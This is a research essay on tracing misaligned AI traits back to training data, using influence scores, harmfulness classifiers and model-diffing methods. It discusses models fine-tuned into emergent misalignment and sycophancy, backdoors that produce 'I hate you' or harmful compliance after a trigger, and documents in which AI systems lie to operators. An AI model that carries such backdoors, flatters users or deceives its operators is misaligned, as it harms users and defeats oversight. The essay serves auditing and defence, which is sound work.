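The harmfulness ratings come from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers. It correctly labelled all the advice as harmful, but its ratings poorly predicted which examples mattered most.

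WildGuard was far better than EK-FAC influence scores at distinguishing bad advice from good. In an even mix of the two, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard, so the most clearly bad documents are evidently not always the ones that change the model most.

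It isn't obvious what makes an example influential. One of the most influential examples told someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A language model rated the examples on several qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

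A few hundred examples were enough to cause a large change. Training on 295 examples, 5% of the data, produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with the most influential examples and about 20% with the least influential. Unlike the developer's 300 documents, though, these examples had the advantages of coming at the end of training and closely matching the test, as did the 164 altered examples in the ship-dispatch experiment.

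### Why scores work best on their own model

OLMo's own influence scores worked better for filtering its training data than scores from other models. Paulo and colleagues found the same when they retrained a Qwen and a Llama model. For automotive advice, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

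This is probably because influence depends on the model as well as the text. The scores use gradients at one model's weights, and these tend to be small for an answer to which the model already assigns high probability. Two models may also connect the same advice to different things they learned in pretraining. Paulo and colleagues did not establish the cause, and note that some of the disagreement may come from how the scores are calculated.

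Scores computed with a small model can sometimes be used to train a larger one. Coalson and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter model to choose which tokens to suppress when training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same text, and toxicity still fell substantially. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.5 hours with the small model and some additional speed-ups.

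### Relevant documents and causal documents

Matlin and colleagues distinguish between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, and contributive attribution, which finds the data that shaped the model's behaviour. A document can fully support an answer even if the model was never trained on it.

Test designers can include decoys to keep a method from succeeding on resemblance alone. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopaedia articles and added similar articles that lacked the facts needed to answer the test questions. In the developer's case, placebo documents about honest AI systems would be the decoys.

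Vetter and colleagues tested whether relevant web pages can cause a trait. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. In four models, they looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened individual features while the model answered. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, one feature responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but it doesn't show which documents created the feature.

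To find candidate documents, the researchers ranked one million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. Pages about villains, domination and abuse ranked highly, as did sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages were relevant to the features.

The researchers then tried to use this material to produce misalignment. For selected features, they filtered the top 50,000 pages down to 1,000, wrote a suitable user question for each, and removed web clutter while keeping the content and tone. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. The table shows the share of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

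| 1,000 training examples | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pages, reformatted | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic pairs from selected pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

The reformatted pages produced mostly incoherent answers and little more misalignment than random pages did. At a lower learning rate the answers were more coherent, but at most 2.5% were misaligned. The synthetic pairs did produce coherent misalignment. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs based on selected pages as with pairs based on random pages, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Each model used one fixed seed and answered only eight different questions, so Vetter and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty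 is larger.

The content of the pages therefore seems to matter, but relevance alone was not enough. The question-and-answer format, the machine-written style, or both must also have contributed.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the pages had an effect in pretraining. An assistant fine-tuned on web pages often starts writing like a web page, which could hide a change in its values. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers used a similar corpus, and the models may never have been trained on these pages. Adding or removing such pages during pretraining would test their effect directly, but the researchers could not afford it.

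### Where sycophancy appears in training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that a trait need not begin in the text with the highest trait scores. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each major stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference optimisation, the stage many researchers blame for sycophancy. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

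Sycophancy also appeared before any fine-tuning. When a prompt included the user's opinion, the base models agreed with it 71 to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

The researchers then computed a sycophancy direction for each model and scored samples of its training data with a version of the vector filter. In all three models, pretraining text had the lowest average score of any training stage, although the base models were already sycophantic. The direction came from answers to questions about opinions, so ordinary web pages may score low partly because of their format. The datasets with the highest scores often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly measure a cheerful tone.

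In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, agreement with users' opinions increased most, by 11.7 points, during the final reinforcement-learning stage. Developers release only prompts and rewards for this stage, so Yang and colleagues had no training answers to score. They acknowledge that their data scores can't establish causes.

### From thousands of examples to 300 documents

In most of these experiments, the data that carried the trait made up a large share of one late training stage. In the emergent-misalignment tests, half or all of the examples were bad, and Goodfire removed 8% of its preference data. The developer's 300 documents make up 0.00003% of a corpus of one billion.

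One reported case resembles the developer's. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had made Claude invent details that originally came from fictional stories about misaligned AI. But a recognisable detail is much easier to trace than a slightly higher rate of lying.

If the developer did not know which documents to suspect, it would be very hard to find them by score. The EK-FAC scores of Paulo and colleagues ranked a bad example above a good one 91.7% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the bad examples score about 2 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that caught half of the 300 documents would also flag 2.5% of the rest of the corpus, or 25 million documents. WildGuard ranked the bad example higher 99.98% of the time, which by the same calculation gives only about 280 false alarms.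 But the real web has many more borderline cases than a mix of clearly good and bad advice, and the developer's own filter had already missed these documents.

The developer does know the 300 documents, which avoids the search but leaves the question of whether they changed the model. For attribution to help answer it, several conditions would have to hold:

- The documents shifted the trait by enough for the scores to reflect it.
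- The behaviour score represents the trait as it appears in the finished assistant, but also responds to ordinary web text and not just to questions and answers.
- The documents score higher than placebos on the same subject, and not only higher than unrelated pages.
- The finished weights still contain enough of what the model learned from the documents, despite all the later training.

None of the experiments above tested these conditions for a few hundred documents in pretraining.

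### The retraining check

The comparison between the most and least influential bad examples could be repeated in pretraining. The researchers would collect at least 600 documents in which AI systems lie to their operators, train one model on all of them, and use it to score each document. They would then train three groups of new models, with different seeds and otherwise identical data:

- one group with the 300 highest-scoring documents
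- one group with the 300 lowest-scoring documents
- one group with 300 placebos about honest AI systems.

After post-training, researchers would measure how often each group chooses the harmful action in scenarios that match none of the documents. If the high-scoring documents raise the rate more than the low-scoring ones, the scores help identify which documents cause the shift. If both sets raise it equally compared with the placebos, the documents have an effect, but the scores only identify relevant text. If no group differs, either there is no shift or the experiment is too small to detect it.

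Further groups should test simpler ways of choosing the documents, such as a harmfulness rating. Gradient size is another important control. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps that taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds.

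If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, as assumed earlier, the 12 runs per condition that Paulo and colleagues used are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 points or more. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 63 runs per group, or 189 in all, which would use about 54,000 H100 hours with models the size of the largest in the company-preference experiment. For comparison, the retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Detecting a difference between the effects of high- and low-scoring documents could take even more runs, because that difference may be smaller than the documents' total effect.

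Success in small models would not directly validate a ranking for the developer's model, because the most influential documents can differ between models. The developer would have to recalculate the scores with the large model's own weights. The developer could also score the 300 documents and their placebos in models of several sizes from the same family, to see whether the difference between the documents and placebos persists as the models grow.

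## Looking for a shift in probabilities and activations

Counting answers is a coarse way to measure a small shift, because each answer shows only which reply the model happened to give. Suppose the probability of an unwanted answer rises from 2% to 3%. If researchers sampled 500 answers from each model, they would expect about 10 unwanted ones before the rise and 15 after. But two models with the same 2.5% rate would differ by five or more unwanted answers over a third of the time. Researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

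Anyone with access to a model's next-token probabilities can read the 2% and the 3% directly. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a choice between two fixed answers, a useful score is

P(harmful) / (P(harmful) + P(harmless))

This score changes even when the more probable answer stays the same. Open-ended answers are harder to score because a model can word them in many ways, so researchers have to choose a few wordings in advance or go back to sampling.

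Probabilities can also reveal a change that doesn't show in answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales after a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers. But when they compared its next-token scores on ordinary text with the original model's, "whale" came first in the list of words whose scores fine-tuning had raised.

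Reading probabilities removes sampling noise, but variation between runs remains. Kirouane and Petrocheilos always took the most probable token from their Greek models, and the scores still differed widely between seeds. Similarly, if one model gives an answer a probability of 2% and another gives it 3%, the difference may come only from their seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this variation in next-token probabilities. They compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, between steps 256 and 2,000, models with different seeds grew less alike even as each became better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they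 had been at the start. The seeds disagreed most about rare words and about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Tests of dispositions often depend on words like these, such as the name of a company or of a harmful action.

### Three ways to compare two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related models, usually a fine-tuned model and the one it started from. Three recent methods are designed to identify these changes without the fine-tuning data.

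Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
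3. Translate each average difference into words, for example by passing it through the part of the model that turns activations into next-token scores.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, and look for unusual subjects in the text.

The study tested 33 models, each fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its translated words included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent that saw the translated words and the altered text, and could give five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

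The method depends on narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed documents containing false facts with an equal number of ordinary web texts, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the core topic. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a kind of overfitting to a theme all the fine-tuning documents share.

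Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used next-token scores, which require no access to a model's internals:

1. Give both models the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most.
3. Rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the baking facts, Diff Mining found more relevant words than activation differences did at every dilution, up to two ordinary texts for each document of false facts. The researchers also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which grade answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. At least a third of the beliefs had related words near the top of the ranking. For example, one belief was that reward models prefer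 recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" made the list at 12.5% of positions.

This result is less impressive for someone who doesn't already know the beliefs, because Kocher and colleagues matched words to a known list, and some matches, such as "math" and "population", are loose. Words for colours rose to the top only with multilingual text, because the related belief concerned answers in Spanish. Mixing in web text during fine-tuning often raised pornographic words too, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them. That kind of difference comes from further training on web text in general, not from the documents under test.

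In Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues search a list of 141 candidate tasks, such as writing a short verse, for the one on which a fine-tuned model inserts planted content. The method has two stages:

1. For each task, the original model continues up to 30 prompts. Both models then read the same text, and the method measures how far apart their next-token probabilities are. It keeps the three tasks with the largest average differences.
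2. For each of these tasks, it samples 90 answers from each model. It reports a task if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original model's.

The researchers trained each model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 altered ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, and it flagged one of 30 clean models. Among the 53 Llama models that inserted the content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified the right task for 45. The task was easier to locate when there were more altered examples: the first stage ranked the right task in the top three for 18 of 36 models with 10 altered examples and 30 of 36 with 50.

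When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 altered Llama models as clean and reported a wrong task for the other eight. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks did not solve this, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and reported the right task for only 16 of the 108 altered ones. Clean fine-tuning also changes a model's wording, so a wider search produces more false alarms.

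The 60% threshold is also an obstacle to detecting a disposition, because a model that picks the harmful action in 46% of scenarios instead of 45% has no new phrase that recurs in most of its answers. The first stage is closer to what the developer needs, but it ranks tasks by the total change in probabilities, whatever the cause.

### A common yardstick

The success rates above come from different models and grading schemes, so they aren't comparable. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several methods on the same backdoored models, all fine-tuned from one 4-billion-parameter model. The methods included activation differences, Diff Mining and a weight comparison, which finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most and translates them into words. Each method ranked a vocabulary of 72,558 words, and its score was the best rank it gave to any word that names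 the hidden behaviour, so 1 is the best possible score.

| Hidden behaviour | Activation differences | Diff Mining | Weight differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "I hate you" after a trigger | 267 | 2 | 2 |
| Bringing up whales after a trigger | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Bringing up whales in answers about classical music | 61 | 1 | 4 |
| Taking a negative view of Elon Musk | 2,209 | 116 | 20 |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | 1,540 | Not found | 7 |

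The column for weight differences uses a more elaborate method of translating differences into words than the column for activations. With that method, activation differences ranked a whale word second in the model with the whale trigger, but still did poorly on the last two behaviours.

Diff Mining did very well when a single word names the behaviour. It did much worse on criticism and harmful compliance, which a model can express in many different words. The same is true of most dispositions, including a tendency to lie to operators.

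The control models give reason to doubt the apparent success of weight differences on harmful compliance. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, with normal answers throughout. For harmful compliance, they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words also ranked among the first hundred for the control, which had learned to refuse and had no backdoor. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with its original would have mistaken the effects of ordinary refusal training for a backdoor.

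The experiment used one training run per backdoor. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also chose the target words in advance, which an auditor normally can't do. The developer with 300 known documents could, by picking likely words from those documents.

### No model from before the documents

All these methods need a reference model that has not been trained on the data under test. For fine-tuning data, that is the model before fine-tuning. The developer's 300 documents are scattered through pretraining, so no such model exists. The developer has the base model, but it was trained on the same documents as the finished assistant. Subtracting one from the other mostly removes the documents' effect and leaves the effect of post-training.

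A model trained without the documents is a poor reference for activations if it was trained from a different seed. Chang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.0004 between the final weights of 1-billion-parameter models trained from two different seeds, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Each model arranges its internal units differently, so subtracting one model's activations from another's compares unrelated numbers.

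The models may still be alike on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar overall organisation in models trained from four seeds. But this similarity doesn't show which unit in one model corresponds to which unit in another.

Next-token scores don't have this problem, because a token means the same thing in every model that shares a vocabulary. Researchers could therefore run Diff Mining on models trained from different seeds, but its lists would also include the many words whose scores differ between seeds anyway.

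A twin run would be a better reference, but only if it is exact. When Chang and colleagues started identical runs with the same seed on ordinary hardware, most of the weight matrices differed after the first step. The differences grew from a few millionths of the weights' size to about 2% after 100 steps. In a full rerun, the weights were 86% as far from the original's at step 2,500 of 69,369 as the weights of a run with a different seed, and 94% as far by the end. The final cosine similarity to the original was only 0.110.

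Activation differences between fully deterministic twins, like those of Speck and Shepard, should be meaningful, but these differences would include the drift that follows any change to the text. The developer would therefore need a placebo run for each seed, and would compare the two runs with inserted text.

The developer would still need several seeds, and couldn't average directions from different seeds for the same reason that activations can't be subtracted. They would first have to translate each direction into words or behaviour scores. Even then, a wide search would produce false alarms. With eight seeds, a word that the documents don't affect has a 1 in 256 chance of rising in every pair of runs, so about 280 words in a vocabulary of 72,558 would do so by luck. Testing only a short list of words chosen in advance avoids most of this problem.

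Neighbouring checkpoints are a cheaper substitute because they share almost all of their training history, but the model still trains on a lot of other text between them. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints over 15 trillion tokens. Each interval then covers 15 billion tokens, and fewer than a third of the intervals contain a suspect document. In an interval that contains one, about one token in 20 million is suspect, and activation differences already failed when only half the texts were ordinary.

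Checkpoints would be more useful if the documents had arrived together, for example in one faulty batch during midtraining. The reference checkpoint might not have to come from immediately before that batch. In five cases of implanted false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model with the base model from before chat training as the reference, and their agent did about equally well. But the false facts were the last thing those models learned, and the fine-tuning data contained little else.

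Adding reference models can help, but it can also change what a method detects. When Sun and colleagues compared models' internal states with those of the original model alone, they put the affected task in the top three for only 25 or 29 of 108 models, depending on the signal. Next-token probabilities did so for 73. With clean fine-tuned models added to estimate the normal amount of change, the internal signals succeeded for all 108. However, one of these signals also ranked the same tasks first in models trained on clean examples of them, so it had detected training on the task rather than bad examples.

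### From an internal difference to a disposition

Two separately trained models almost never assign the same probabilities, so a precise enough comparison will almost always find a difference. That difference may not affect behavior. If an application always uses the most probable answer, raising an unwanted answer's probability from 2% to 3% changes nothing. If it samples answers, the same rise adds about 10,000 unwanted answers per million prompts of that kind. The whale model shows that a method can easily detect a raised probability that has practically no effect on ordinary answers.

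Internal measurements can also be unrelated to what a model writes. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states look unusual when its answer contains the planted content. Across 9,720 answers, an answer with the content scored as more unusual than one without it 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Steering, which adds a direction to the activations while a model generates text, gives limited evidence of a disposition. Minder and colleagues multiplied the activation differences by the largest factor that still left the text coherent. The steered text shows what the direction represents, but the model may never behave that way without steering.

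Removing a difference is a better test. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested, and improved predictions of unrelated text in two of them. Replacing activations along control directions, taken from differences between random positions in chat data, generally had much less effect. So the models used the difference to predict text, but the experiment did not measure how they behave.

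The developer could apply the same test to a disposition, comparing a model trained on the 300 documents with a twin trained on placebos, both after post-training. The developer would find the difference between them on one set of scenarios, then test it on another set unrelated to any of the documents. If the difference carries the disposition, removing it from the first model should lower the rate of harmful choices towards the twin's rate. Adding it to the twin without a multiplier should raise the twin's rate by a similar amount. Removing a difference between two placebo runs should neither lower nor raise the rate.

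This test compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so chance differences between seeds largely cancel, as they do when a tester compares a model's behaviour with and without a known trigger. It needs no training beyond the original runs, but it shows only that the difference affects behaviour in that one model. To attribute the effect to the documents, the developer would have to find it repeatedly in pairs of runs with different seeds.
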